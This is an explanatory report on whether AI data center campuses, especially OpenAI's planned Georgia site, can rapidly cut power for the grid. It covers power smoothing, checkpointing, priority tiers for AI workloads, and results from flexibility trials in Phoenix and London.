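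In 2024, Southern Company engineers listed forced oscillations among the risks from data centers (Shah and Sharma, *Interconnection and Integration of Large Loads*). By June 2026, the company was presenting limits on power fluctuations in two bands, 0.1 to 5 Hz and 5 to 55 Hz (Fuller, 2026, *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*). The swings that Choukse and colleagues measured fall inside the lower band.

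### Smoothing the swings

Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three ways to flatten the load. One is software that gives a chip extra work whenever its activity drops. Their version, Firefly, ran unneeded matrix multiplications and could hold a chip at its full rated power. It slowed the training job by less than 5 percent, but it wasted energy, and a fault in the filler work could crash the job.

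NVIDIA built another method into the GB200. An operator can set how fast a chip's power may rise or fall, a minimum power level while the job is running, and a *stop delay*, which is how long the chip stays at that minimum after its work stops. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of rated power, this method increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Power still varied, because the minimum could be set no higher than 90 percent and brief peaks could reach 110 percent. If a utility allowed only 10 MW of variation on a 100 MW job, this method alone wouldn't be enough.

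Extra wear is another limit, and estimates of it differ. Choukse and colleagues consider the GB200 feature's expected lifespan reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years, though they note that it depends on use. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the service life of the smoothing built into some newer NVIDIA racks at one to two years. Oracle cites this as a reason to use its own software, which also fills the dips in power with extra work.

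Energy storage in the rack avoids most of the waste by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they calculate. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the company's GB300 power supplies store 65 joules per chip and cut peak demand on the grid by 30 percent in one training test. But 65 joules would run a 1,000-watt chip for only 65 milliseconds. Storage this small can flatten brief swings but can't carry a campus through a one-minute ramp, though large batteries could.

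Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage for the repeated swings with chip settings or software for the longer ramps at the start and end of a job. They reason that storage big enough for the ramps would be expensive and rarely used. The same chip settings could help a campus make a controlled cut. For example, a 1,000-watt chip that had to drop to 625 watts in a minute would need to ramp down at 6.25 watts per second.

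A chip whose smoothing settings include a high minimum power and a long stop delay would keep drawing power after the controller paused its job, because the smoothing system would fill the pause like any other dip. The controller would therefore have to change those settings when it paused the job. Switching smoothing off would be risky, since power swings from the remaining jobs could hide the ramp from the utility. Power caps reduce those swings because they lower the peaks and leave the low points about where they were.

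### Working out 1,000 MW in 60 seconds

The Georgia campus would have to shed 16.7 MW every second to cut 1,000 MW in 60 seconds. That is as much power as about 130 of the London clusters draw together.

If cooling power falls more slowly than computing power, computing power has to fall by more than the 31 percent cut in the site's total load. OpenAI hasn't published the campus's ratio of total power to computing power, so this calculation assumes 1.2, the design figure for the supercomputer on which Constantinescu and Atienza based their cooling model. The campus would then use 3,200 ÷ 1.2 = 2,667 MW for computing and 533 MW for cooling and everything else. If the 533 MW didn't fall at all within the minute, the whole 1,000 MW cut would have to come from computing, a drop of 37.5 percent. The drop would be 34 percent at a ratio of 1.1 and nearly 41 percent at 1.3.

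Power caps alone might not achieve this. If chips made up half of the computing load and the rest of the servers' power use stayed the same, chip power would have to fall by 75 percent, more than GridPilot's lowest cap allowed. If chips made up 70 percent, their power would have to fall by about 54 percent, which might be possible but would slow the work badly.

Pausing jobs can cut power further than capping them. If paused servers drew 13 percent of their full power, like the idle V100 chips, the campus would have to pause about 43 percent of its computing. If they drew 30 percent, it would have to pause about 54 percent. Real servers could well draw closer to 30 percent, because processors and network equipment stay on. Capping urgent jobs and pausing the rest would probably work better than either control alone.

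As the cooling slows to match the reduced computing, the campus could bring some of the computing back. It would end the first minute with 1,667 MW of computing and 533 MW of other load, or 2,200 MW in total. If the other load later fell in proportion to the computing, the campus could restore 167 MW of computing, bringing it to 1,833 MW, without raising the total. It would probably restore somewhat less, because pumps and fans can't slow below their minimum speeds.

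A rate of 16.7 MW per second is well within what the hardware can do. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI sites can already change their load by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a large job starts, saves a checkpoint or recovers from a fault. Those changes are driven by the training job, though, and a campus responding to a dispatch has to bring its load to the required level and hold it there.

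A fast cut also has to comply with the utility's rules. Of the seven utilities and grid operators that Zahedi and colleagues compared, only Southern Company sets a numerical limit on how fast a large load may ramp, 20 MW per minute in normal operation. A 1,000 MW cut within a minute would be 50 times as fast. The limit may not apply to a cut that the utility orders, but the Georgia contract or the site's operating procedures would need to make that clear. Other operators may follow, since *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026), from California's grid operator CAISO, also proposes ramp limits.

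### What could break at this scale

A lost message leaves some chips running at full power. In a 1,000 MW cut, the campus would fall 10 MW short if servers responsible for 1 percent of the cut missed their commands, and 100 MW short if a building responsible for a tenth of it did. Because the chips respond quickly, a controller could check the meter after ten or twenty seconds, resend the commands, and order larger cuts from other buildings if some chips still didn't respond.

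Engineers would also have to decide what a server does when it loses contact with the controller. If it keeps running normally, a network failure during a grid emergency could prevent the cut. If it lowers its power automatically, the same failure on an ordinary day could shed hundreds of megawatts unnecessarily. As a compromise, each server could store its instructions and a time limit in advance, then follow them when it receives a brief local signal.

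Buildings can also fail to coordinate. Suppose ten buildings each had to shed 100 MW. If they took turns, each ramping down over six seconds, the campus's load would fall at a steady 16.7 MW per second. If they all dropped their load at once, the grid would suddenly lose 1,000 MW of demand. A shared clock and a ramp rate set for each building would prevent this, provided each building's load was independent of the others.

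Training runs may break that condition. Choukse and colleagues note that one job can spread across several data centers on the same grid. If the controller paused the part of the job in one building, chips in the others would soon stop to wait for results, and the campus could shed much more load than intended. Capping only some of a job's chips has a milder effect of the same kind, because the uncapped chips finish early and wait for the slower ones. The controller therefore needs to treat each large job as a unit, even when it spans several buildings.

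Electrical protection could turn a planned cut into a much larger one. A storm that makes the utility call for a 1,000 MW cut could also cause repeated voltage dips like those in Virginia in 2024, and the whole campus might then drop off the grid. An abrupt cut could also raise the local voltage enough to trip equipment with tight high-voltage settings.

Southern Company's studies of a new site cover voltage and frequency during a grid fault and after a sudden loss of load without a fault, according to Fuller's presentation. Zahedi and colleagues report that the company also checks that a large site can curtail its load and control its ramp before declaring it fully ready. These checks could catch bad settings early, but engineers would need to repeat them as new buildings and chips arrive, because the campus will keep growing until 2032.

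Returning to full power may be harder than cutting it, because jobs that stopped together may all restart when the event ends, along with queued work. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (Kim, 2026) includes measurements from a 50 MW site in the United States where the load rose sharply when a training run started. Kim proposes using such jumps to steady generators just after a line fault, but his simulations assume that the extra load arrives all at once after a set delay. He acknowledges that real data centers would have to prove they could respond that way.

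NVIDIA says power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. In Phoenix, the utilities therefore required the cluster to take 15 minutes to ramp back up and to stay below its earlier average load, so that it wouldn't "snap back". On the Georgia campus, Southern Company's limit of 20 MW per minute would make the ramp last 50 minutes. The controller would have to restart jobs in batches and raise their power caps gradually, so some paused jobs would wait most of an hour after the utility no longer needed the cut.

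## Which AI work can be paused, slowed or moved?

Fine-tuning, small experiments and inference that nobody is waiting for are the easiest work to interrupt. Live chat can slow down somewhat or move to another region, if that region has free chips. The largest training runs can stop too, because no customer is waiting for them, but stopping and restarting them is awkward and delays the next model. The mix of jobs on the campus determines whether OpenAI could shed 1,000 MW without disrupting its most valuable work.

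### Large pretraining runs

*Pretraining* is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. One run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Slowing or pausing the run delays the new model but doesn't affect people using existing products. The run could pause for hours or even days without technical harm, so the limit on how long it can pause is mostly commercial.

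Even so, Varun Sivaram, Emerald AI's chief executive, told the energy podcast Volts that these runs are probably the "least amenable" to his company's methods. The runs have to keep huge numbers of chips synchronized, often across several data centers. Sivaram sells flexibility software, so he has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

### What a checkpoint saves, and how long it takes

A checkpoint contains much more than the model itself. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two bytes hold the working copy, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy and two running averages that help determine the next adjustment. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model is therefore about 14 terabytes. The run also has to record its place in the training data so that it doesn't skip or repeat any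 when it resumes.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports timings from a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips that trained a 102-billion-parameter model. The run saved a checkpoint every 1.4 to 3.3 hours, depending on the stage of training. Each save took roughly 18 to 32 seconds, an estimate based on readings taken every 30 seconds. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes saving a checkpoint every 100 training steps, or about every 33 minutes at roughly 20 seconds per step.

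A run like Lablup's could probably save within a minute of a signal, but only just. Runs normally save at the end of a step. If the signal came at the start of a 20-second step like Meta's, a 32-second save would finish after 52 seconds, leaving eight seconds to bring the power down.

A larger model might miss the deadline. Saving 14 terabytes would take almost six minutes at the 40 gigabytes per second that Lablup's cluster averaged during saves, or 56 seconds at the storage system's maximum of 250 gigabytes per second. The cluster averaged far less than the maximum because many servers were writing at once, and each request spent 93 percent of its time in a queue. A bigger campus would have faster storage, but its engineers would have to solve the queuing problem too.

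One way around this is to save the model's state to memory first. Han and colleagues' system keeps small, frequent updates in each server's own memory and in a neighboring server's, and copies the full state to permanent storage in the background. It saved models of up to 40 billion parameters in under ten seconds, though on only 16 chips. Copies in memory survive a pause but disappear if the servers lose power, so the operator would have to finish the copy to storage before switching them off.

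Most training runs could save a checkpoint before power is cut if they had ten minutes' notice. Without notice, the controller can cap the chips' power and save at that lower level, or freeze the job in memory. If neither works, the run restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats all the work done since. Lablup found that 23 abnormal stops lost an average of 0.98 hours of training each.

Saving more often reduces this loss. Lablup used a standard formula for the best interval:

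T = √(2δM)

Here δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. With 18-second saves and a failure every 56 hours, the best interval between saves is about 45 minutes, a third of the 2.2-hour interval used for most of the training run. A few grid calls a year would barely change the best interval, because hardware failures are much more common.

Restarting takes longer than saving. Lablup's run needed 33 minutes on average to load its checkpoint and data. Meta's engineers cut recovery to about ten minutes on 98,000 chips, and more than three of those minutes were spent reconnecting the chips to each other. A job frozen in memory can skip most of this, so freezing is attractive for a brief power reduction.

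### Why a run can't simply lose a third of its chips

The chips in a conventional large training run need each other's results at every step, so one failed chip stops the whole job, which then restarts from the last checkpoint. Lablup notes that a single slow server can also delay the entire run.

To cut one run's power by a modest amount, the operator should therefore cap all its chips equally. The run then continues more slowly and needs no restart. Stopping jobs makes more sense when caps can't cut power enough, or when the campus has many independent jobs and can stop some of them. In Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues found that they affected the fewest jobs when they paused the most flexible ones first. Combining caps with pauses, and spreading the slowdown across jobs according to how much each could tolerate, gave a better balance between total output and the number of jobs affected.

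Meta's newer design loosens the constraint. It trains 10 to 20 complete copies of the model, called replicas, each on thousands of chips within one building or part of one. The replicas work on different data and combine their results after each step. If a chip fails, its replica drops out and the others carry on. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) calls this the "shrink phase". Salpekar and colleagues report that the design cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three.

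In principle, a run with 15 replicas could drop five when the utility asked for less power use and continue on the other ten. But Meta built the system for failures, which usually remove one replica for a short time, and its engineers tested the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 chips. Losing a third of the replicas for four hours would reduce the data in every step during that time, and researchers might prefer a pause to an unplanned change in the training recipe.

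### Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and experiments

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts. This is inference, but no customer is waiting for the output, so slowing it only means that researchers get fewer attempts per hour. The best time to pause is between rounds.

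Attempts in progress are harder to pause because the chip's memory holds the model's working data on what it has read and written so far. *PowerSlider* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.3 gigabytes of this data for 4,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. Unless the chips stay on, the data is lost, and the system has to recompute it or abandon the attempt. An attempt that uses outside software, for example to test code, can also time out. Another site could generate some of the attempts, but it would need regular copies of the model as it changes.

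*Fine-tuning* adjusts a finished model for a narrower purpose. Sivaram told Volts that these jobs can run more slowly or start later. They are also the easiest training work to move. Han and colleagues put a full checkpoint for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 112 gigabytes, which would take nine seconds to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The trillion-parameter checkpoint would take 19 minutes. A customer who ordered the fine-tuning may notice a delay of several hours. Otherwise the delay affects only the team that wanted the result.

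Researchers also run many small experiments before committing to a large run. These are mostly independent, so a controller can stop some and leave the rest running. They can usually wait until the event ends, though the researcher loses an afternoon. Tests of computing speed are an exception because slowing the chip spoils the result, so the controller has to let the test finish or start it again later.

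### Inference that can wait, and inference that can't

*Batch inference* means running a model on a large set of requests with a deadline hours away, such as labeling a million documents. Pausing between requests loses almost no work, and the remaining queue can move to another site. The customer notices only if the job misses its deadline. Companies already charge for speed. Li and colleagues cite Google's "Flex" tier for its Gemini models, which costs less but has slower and less predictable replies.

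Live chat can't be delayed in the same way. A reply that takes seven seconds instead of five may annoy few people, but pausing chat for three hours is an outage. The operator has to keep answering with less power, move the requests elsewhere, or answer fewer of them.

Lowering a chip's clock speed slows some stages of a reply more than others. Calculation speed limits how fast a chip can read the user's prompt, so reading slows almost in proportion to the clock speed. Writing the answer depends more on how fast the memory can deliver data. Li and colleagues found that NVIDIA A100 chips handling no more than 128 requests at once lost little output until the clock speed dropped below 57 percent of its maximum. With 256 or more requests, output fell nearly in proportion to the clock speed.

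Their software runs reading and writing on separate chips and slows the writing chips first. In a test with a heavy load of reasoning requests and 30 percent less power, it kept 78.3 percent of the normal useful output (replies that arrived on time), compared with 47.6 percent for the best of five other methods. Even with good software, a 31 percent cut spread evenly over a campus like OpenAI's could therefore noticeably reduce service.

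An operator can also change the *batch size*, the number of requests a chip handles together. Smaller batches use less power but leave more requests waiting. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) simulates changing the batch size to steady the voltage on a local network, and *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) estimates how far an operator can change it before replies miss their time targets. Larger batches leave fewer requests waiting and use more power per chip, but they produce more text per unit of energy. The operator can therefore pack the requests onto fewer servers in larger batches and turn off the empty ones, though each reply then takes longer.

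*Inference as Flexibility* (2026) proposes shrinking inference batches when a training job on the same site starts up, so that the total load rises more slowly. Changing the batch size needs no extra hardware, but users will only wait so long for a response, which limits how much it can change. The proposal still relies on batteries for the rest of the smoothing.

If these measures aren't enough, the company can impose *rate limits*, which restrict how many requests each user may send, probably starting with free accounts. It could also answer with a smaller model, which uses less computing per reply, but it would have to load that model before the signal comes. Users might not notice the change on simple questions, though a business that has tested its product on a particular model might object.

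*Coding agents*, which write and run code over many steps, fall between chat and batch work. A developer who has left an agent working for half an hour is less likely to notice a 20 percent slowdown than someone watching a chat reply appear. But agents often read long files and histories, and reading is the stage that slows most when chips slow down. Pausing an agent is safest between steps, because stopping mid-step can break a connection or a running test. Another site can often run the model while the agent's files stay where they are.

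### Sending requests to another region

Fortune (2025) and NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* both propose sending live requests to a data center where the grid has power to spare. Sivaram told Volts that Emerald AI and Oracle had moved queries from Virginia to Chicago while keeping replies within acceptable delays. Distance adds little delay, since a signal in optical fiber covers 1,000 miles in about eight milliseconds.

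A new question is easy to redirect to another site. To continue a conversation already under way, the new site must either receive the model's saved intermediate calculations or reprocess the whole conversation, which takes extra computing. Contracts and laws may also require some customers' data to stay in a particular place.

The harder requirement is spare chips. Moving 300 MW of live inference out of Georgia takes roughly 300 MW of similar chips elsewhere, with the right models loaded. An AI company short of computing capacity won't leave that many idle. It could make room by pausing batch jobs or training at the receiving site, which would keep that site's power use about level but delay the paused work.

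Bad weather can also strain several regions at once. In January 2026, the Department of Energy's emergency orders on backup generators covered PJM, the Carolinas and Texas. A company planning to move Georgia's requests to Virginia or Texas might have found both grids short of power. West Coast sites would be a better fallback for a Georgia evening peak, because evening comes three hours later there.

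### Priority tiers

Somebody has to label the jobs, because a chip's power readings don't show whether a delay would matter to anyone. For the Phoenix trial, Colangelo and colleagues defined four tiers, each with a limit on how much a job's average output could fall over three to six hours.

| Tier | Largest average slowdown | Equivalent full stop in six hours | Jobs in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
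| Flex 0 | None | None | Most inference |
| Flex 1 | 10% | 36 minutes | Some inference |
| Flex 2 | 25% | 90 minutes | Some fine-tuning and inference |
| Flex 3 | 50% | 3 hours | Pretraining, other fine-tuning and some inference |

Because the limits are averages, a Flex 3 job could stop completely during a three-hour event and run normally for the next three hours. If the limit applied to the event alone, the job would have to do half its usual work during that time.

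In Emerald AI's commercial deployments, customers label their own jobs. They can also specify whether each job may be slowed, paused or moved, since some jobs can tolerate one of these but not another. OpenAI would label its own research jobs on the Georgia campus, but for paying customers' jobs it would need terms those customers had agreed to.

Li and colleagues propose such terms for live inference. Replies may take up to α times as long as usual, for no more than a fraction ρ of the time. With α = 2 and ρ = 0.02, a reply that usually takes five seconds could take up to ten, for up to 175 hours a year. This roughly matches Sivaram's estimate, reported by Fortune, that data centers would need to be flexible less than 2 percent of the time.

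### How the mix of work changes the answer

OpenAI has not published a split between training and inference for the Georgia campus, and it may not settle one until the first power arrives in 2028. To show how much the split matters, the figures below compare two mixes from the Phoenix trial, one with 80 percent training and 20 percent inference and one with half of each. They treat all the inference as live and use the earlier assumptions of 2,667 MW of computing and paused servers that draw 30 percent of full power. They show the cut at the site meter after cooling has fallen in proportion to computing.

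| Action | 80% training, 20% live inference | 50% of each |
|---|---|---|
| Pause all training | 1,792 MW | 1,120 MW |
| Pause half the training at a time | 896 MW | 560 MW |
| Pause half the training and cut live inference power by 20% | 1,024 MW | 880 MW |

The campus could cut its load by 1,000 MW while keeping nearly half its training running if most of its work were training, but it would have to pause almost all its training if the work were split evenly between training and inference. The cut is harder to make in the first minute, before the cooling slows down. With the even split, pausing all the training would then save only 933 MW, and the other 67 MW would have to come from cutting live inference.

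These figures also assume that OpenAI would pause any training job. Suppose that in the training-heavy mix, one flagship run uses half the training power and the company exempts it. Pausing every other training job would save 896 MW, so even this campus would fall short unless it also reduced the power used for live inference.

### Would an operator want to use this flexibility?

AI computing is much easier to interrupt than most industrial work. Unlike a half-finished melt of steel, a computing job can be saved to disk or finished in another state ten milliseconds later. Large training runs also stop often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes, or about 80 a day. Engineers have therefore already built the checkpoints and restart software needed to respond to a grid call, although a four-hour cut in power lasts far longer than a typical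 recovery.

The case against deferring work is that the chips are expensive and the operator has work for all of them. Without spare capacity, the operator can only make up a delayed job by taking time from other jobs. On Lablup's cluster, large training sessions occupied the machines about 96.6 percent of the time. Deferring work on a cluster that busy mostly reduces the total amount of work done.

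Payments for demand response are unlikely to persuade an operator to shed load. Sivaram acknowledged to Volts that they are far less lucrative than access to power a data center couldn't otherwise get. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that campuses will become flexible only if policy creates a market for flexibility. A bigger or earlier grid connection is a strong reward, but the operator gets it at the start and bears the cost of the cuts for years afterward.

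This objection is more about cost than engineering, and the cost of interrupting a job varies enormously. Sivaram expects operators to rank jobs by that cost, and to delay some batch inference and fine-tuning before using an on-site battery because the delay would cost so little. A small cut in load might affect only those jobs, but a cut of nearly a third would probably force OpenAI to choose between interrupting training of its next model and service to its current users.

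## What have live trials shown?

In a London trial in December 2025, software cut an AI cluster's power use by 30 percent in under 40 seconds. The cluster drew only 130 kilowatts (0.13 megawatts). Google and OpenAI have signed contracts for cuts thousands of times larger, but neither has published test results at that scale.

### Phoenix, May 2025

Emerald AI's first field trial used 256 NVIDIA A100 chips in an Oracle cloud data center in Phoenix, Arizona. At 400 watts each, the chips could draw up to about 100 kW in total. Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, required the cluster to reduce its power to 25 percent below its average load over 15 minutes, stay there for three hours, and return to normal over another 15 minutes.

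May 3, 2025 was a hot day, and demand on Salt River Project's grid peaked at 6 p.m., according to NVIDIA. The cluster met the terms through the peak by capping chips' power and pausing jobs. Two days earlier, it had met the same terms for Arizona Public Service's peak without capping any chip's power, because the software paused some jobs and ran others on fewer chips.

The jobs were small by the standards of the leading AI companies. They included pretraining models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuning and running inference on 8-billion-parameter models. Colangelo and colleagues arranged the jobs in four mixes, each filling 32 servers, and gave every job a priority tier from Flex 0 (no slowdown) to Flex 3 (a loss of up to half its average output).

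| Mix | Training and fine-tuning servers | Inference servers | Flex 0 | Flex 1 | Flex 2 | Flex 3 | Output the cluster may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 36% |
| 2 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 25% |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 35% |
| 4 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 38% |

The last column averages the tiers' limits, weighted by the number of servers in each.

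Every job stayed within its tier's limit in both events, and the software left Flex 0 jobs alone. Colangelo and colleagues report the same result in all 33 of the trial's experiments, which lasted three to six hours each and included 212 jobs. A peer-reviewed version of the study later appeared in *Nature Energy*.

These limits allowed large slowdowns. Even the second mix, which had the most protected work, could lose a quarter of its output. Averaged over six hours, that would let the cluster run at half speed throughout a three-hour event, and a 25 percent power cut should reduce output by less than half. The result therefore depends on how the jobs were labeled, and the same software might have failed with more jobs in Flex 0.

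The trial also provides little evidence about one-minute cuts, because the utilities allowed 15 minutes for each cut and the team had forecasts of the peaks. In the test closest to an emergency, a re-enactment of a power plant failure in California in August 2020, the cluster cut its power by 15 percent and then by another 10 percent. However, the published results average power over five-minute windows, so they can't show whether the cluster responded within a minute.

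Colangelo and colleagues measured power at the chips, so the 25 percent reduction seems to apply to the chips alone. If the chips drew 50 to 70 percent of the servers' power and nothing else changed, the servers' power would have fallen by only about 13 to 18 percent.

### London, December 2025

The London trial came much closer to what a one-minute cut would require. It used 96 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell Ultra chips, in three racks at a data center that the cloud company Nebius was bringing into service. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* quotes Steve Smith of National Grid as saying that the test went further than earlier American ones because it covered the processors and other computing equipment as well as the AI chips. The test didn't cover the building's cooling.

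Emerald AI and Nebius kept the cluster busy for five days, mostly by fine-tuning models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. A scheduler started a randomly chosen job whenever chips came free, so some jobs started and finished several times an hour. The control software did not receive this schedule in advance.

National Grid and EPRI sent 22 dispatch events during the five days. They chose each event's notice period, size of cut, ramps down and back up, and duration without telling Emerald AI beforehand. Some events required an immediate cut with no notice.

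One surprise test imitated the British power failure of August 2019, and the cluster cut its power by 30 percent in under 40 seconds. In another, it cut its power by 40 percent in roughly one minute. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* reports cuts of "up to 40%" with "sub‑minute response times", which slightly overstates the speed of the larger cut.

In another test, National Grid and EPRI sent four unannounced events within ten hours, two of which required an immediate cut. The published response times for those two differ slightly. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius report about 30 and 70 seconds, while Williams and colleagues report under 40 seconds and one minute. By the first account, one response missed a one-minute deadline by about ten seconds.

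Part of the uncertainty may come from the measurements. The chips gave readings of their own power about every second, but Nebius's rack meters gave readings only every 20 seconds or every minute. Emerald AI used a model to estimate the total power in between. A 40-second response spans only two or three meter readings, so the estimate of its exact timing depends on that model.

In the longer tests, the cluster held cuts of 10 to 40 percent for the full required time, which ranged from two to ten hours. The partners report that the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 percent of their normal performance. That figure comes from the ten-hour test, where the cut was only 10 percent, so it isn't a good guide to a 31 percent cut like the one planned in Georgia. Lower-priority jobs absorbed most of the cut by slowing down or waiting, and the partners give no comparable figure for them.

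Two other tests had the cluster follow a changing target. In one, it reduced its power in step with a surge of nearly 1,000 MW in national demand, recorded when millions of people switched on their kettles during the Euro 2020 soccer match between England and Germany. In the other, it adjusted its power every five minutes to use less when Britain's electricity was more carbon-intensive. EPRI says this cut emissions by more than 10 percent during the test.

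Emerald AI's best-known claim about the trial is that the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets. Williams and colleagues at one point call these targets "events", and a review of the field, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), repeats the mistake, but there were only 22 events. The carbon test alone would have set 12 targets an hour, so it may account for much of the total. Meeting every target in 22 events is still a good result, but it is much weaker evidence than doing so in 200 separate emergencies would be.

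### Moving requests from Virginia to Chicago

The same month, Emerald AI and Oracle tested whether a cluster under strain could shift some of its inference to another region. They used two identical 60 kW clusters of 80 NVIDIA H100 chips, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. Software lowered the Ashburn chips to a cap of 375 watts each over 15 minutes and held them there for three hours. As the Ashburn cluster slowed, a load balancer sent more requests to Chicago.

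About 10 percent of the traffic moved, and Chicago's power rose by 3.1 kW. The average wait for the first word of a reply grew by about 30 milliseconds in Ashburn, which few users would notice. The wait in Chicago rose briefly, until more chips there began handling requests.

Williams and colleagues call this "live inference traffic", but a benchmarking tool generated the requests. Chicago also had spare chips. EPRI's *DCFlex Data Center Flexible Load Initiative* (2026) reports that the demonstration could shift up to 100 percent of the load, but describes the test as small-scale.

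### Larger sites and contracts

The Phoenix, London and Ashburn–Chicago tests all belong to DCFlex, an EPRI program with more than 65 members. In April 2026, EPRI listed nine DCFlex projects, which it expects to finish by mid-2028. Some don't involve slowing down computing, such as a study in Paris of how equipment copes with grid faults and a test in Dallas of a different fuel for backup generators. Google is managing cloud workloads at its site in Lenoir, North Carolina. Emerald AI and Oracle also ran a single-site test in Chicago in the fall of 2025.

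The next big step is Aurora, a nearly 100 MW data center in Virginia. Emerald AI and its partners planned to open it in 2026, and EPRI scheduled a flexibility test there for late that year.

EPRI has also used the trials to develop Flex MOSAIC, which sorts flexible loads into five classes. Most of the classes assume a day's notice. Even the two most responsive assume more than five minutes' notice, so a campus that could cut its load within a minute of a surprise signal would exceed the requirements of every class. Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, supports the framework. This suggests that utilities can find a flexible load useful without one-minute cuts, though it doesn't show what the Georgia contract requires.

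Google has more experience than most companies with real grid events. In 2024, it reduced the power used for machine learning during three grid events with Omaha Public Power District, a Nebraska utility, according to Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*. It had earlier postponed less urgent work, such as processing YouTube videos, to help grid operators in Belgium and Taiwan. Google does not say how many megawatts it cut in these cases or how quickly it responded.

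By March 2026, Google had contracts with five US utilities for 1,000 MW of demand response (Terrell, 2026, *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*). OpenAI has promised up to 1,000 MW from a single campus. Michael Terrell, who leads Google's advanced energy work, cautions that each data center can provide only limited flexibility, and that some locations won't provide any.

Some companies advertise much faster responses than London's. CPower, Bentaus and Supermicro say in *Joint test proves GPU-based workloads can be real-time grid resources* that their servers responded to a full cycle of signals from California's grid operator in under 20 milliseconds. The 20-millisecond figure probably measures how fast the signal traveled rather than how fast the power fell, because the GridPilot controller needed 97 milliseconds to bring three chips to a new power level.

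### What happened in real emergencies?

The US government has relied on backup generators in recent emergencies. During the July 2026 heat wave, the Department of Energy told East Coast data centers to use their generators so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October allowed large customers to be moved onto backup power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Data centers on generators can keep computing, so these emergencies provide little evidence about flexible computing.

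The largest sudden drops in data center load have been accidental. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that about 3,800 MW of data center load left the grid in northern Virginia on July 22, 2026. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that it happened at about 7:55 a.m. and that sensors as far away as Chicago detected the voltage disturbance.

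The event shows that data centers can take gigawatts off the grid in under a minute, but nobody chose the size or timing of the drop. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that such events make it harder for the industry to sell flexibility to grid operators. He wants data centers to coordinate their protection settings with utilities so that the next big drop comes at an operator's request.

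| Test or event | Size of load | Depth of cut | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Omaha, 2024 | Not given | Not given (three events) | Not given |
| Phoenix, May 2025 | About 0.1 MW | 25% of chip power for 3 hours | 15 minutes |
| London, surprise tests, December 2025 | 0.13 MW | 30% | Under 40 seconds |
| | 0.13 MW | 40% | About 1 minute |
| London, long tests, December 2025 | 0.13 MW | 10–40% for 2–10 hours | Set by each signal |
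| Ashburn to Chicago, December 2025 | 0.06 MW per site | About 10% of requests moved | 15 minutes |
| Google's contracts, March 2026 | Several data centers | 1,000 MW in total | Not given |
| Northern Virginia, July 2026 (accidental) | Many data centers | About 3,800 MW | Under a minute |
| Aurora | Nearly 100 MW | Test due in late 2026 | Test due in late 2026 |
| OpenAI in Georgia, from 2028 | 3,200 MW | Up to 1,000 MW | Not public |

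### How far do the results carry over to Georgia?

The whole London cluster drew about 130 kW, so its 30 percent cut was only 39 kW. The Georgia cut, at 1,000 MW, would be more than 25,000 times as large.

Supporters argue that the method doesn't depend on size. Emerald AI's Varun Sivaram says in National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* that it "can be applied to much larger AI factories". He told Colvin (2025), in *Companies like OpenAI are sucking up power at a historic rate*, that if all AI data centers worked this way, the world could already meet OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's reported goal of 250,000 MW of new power for data centers.

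Colvin also writes that researchers at Duke University tested the concept and found it worked. NVIDIA describes the Duke study as an estimate of how many new data centers the US grid could support if they cut their power by a quarter for less than 200 hours a year. The study is evidence that such cuts would be useful, but it doesn't show that data centers can make them.

Sivaram's basic point about scale is reasonable, because a power cap works on each chip separately and so should save about as much power per chip in a cluster of two million as in a cluster of 96. The priority tiers don't depend on cluster size either.

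A large campus's power use could be easier to predict, because errors on independent jobs partly cancel. In Phoenix, the software's power predictions had a typical error of 4.5 percent with six to eight jobs running at once. If a campus ran 100 times as many independent jobs of similar size, the error would shrink by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, to about 0.45 percent. On 2,667 MW of computing, that is 12 MW. But errors don't cancel when the jobs' power use rises and falls together, or when the model is wrong about every chip in the same way. If the error stayed at 4.5 percent, it would be about 120 MW.

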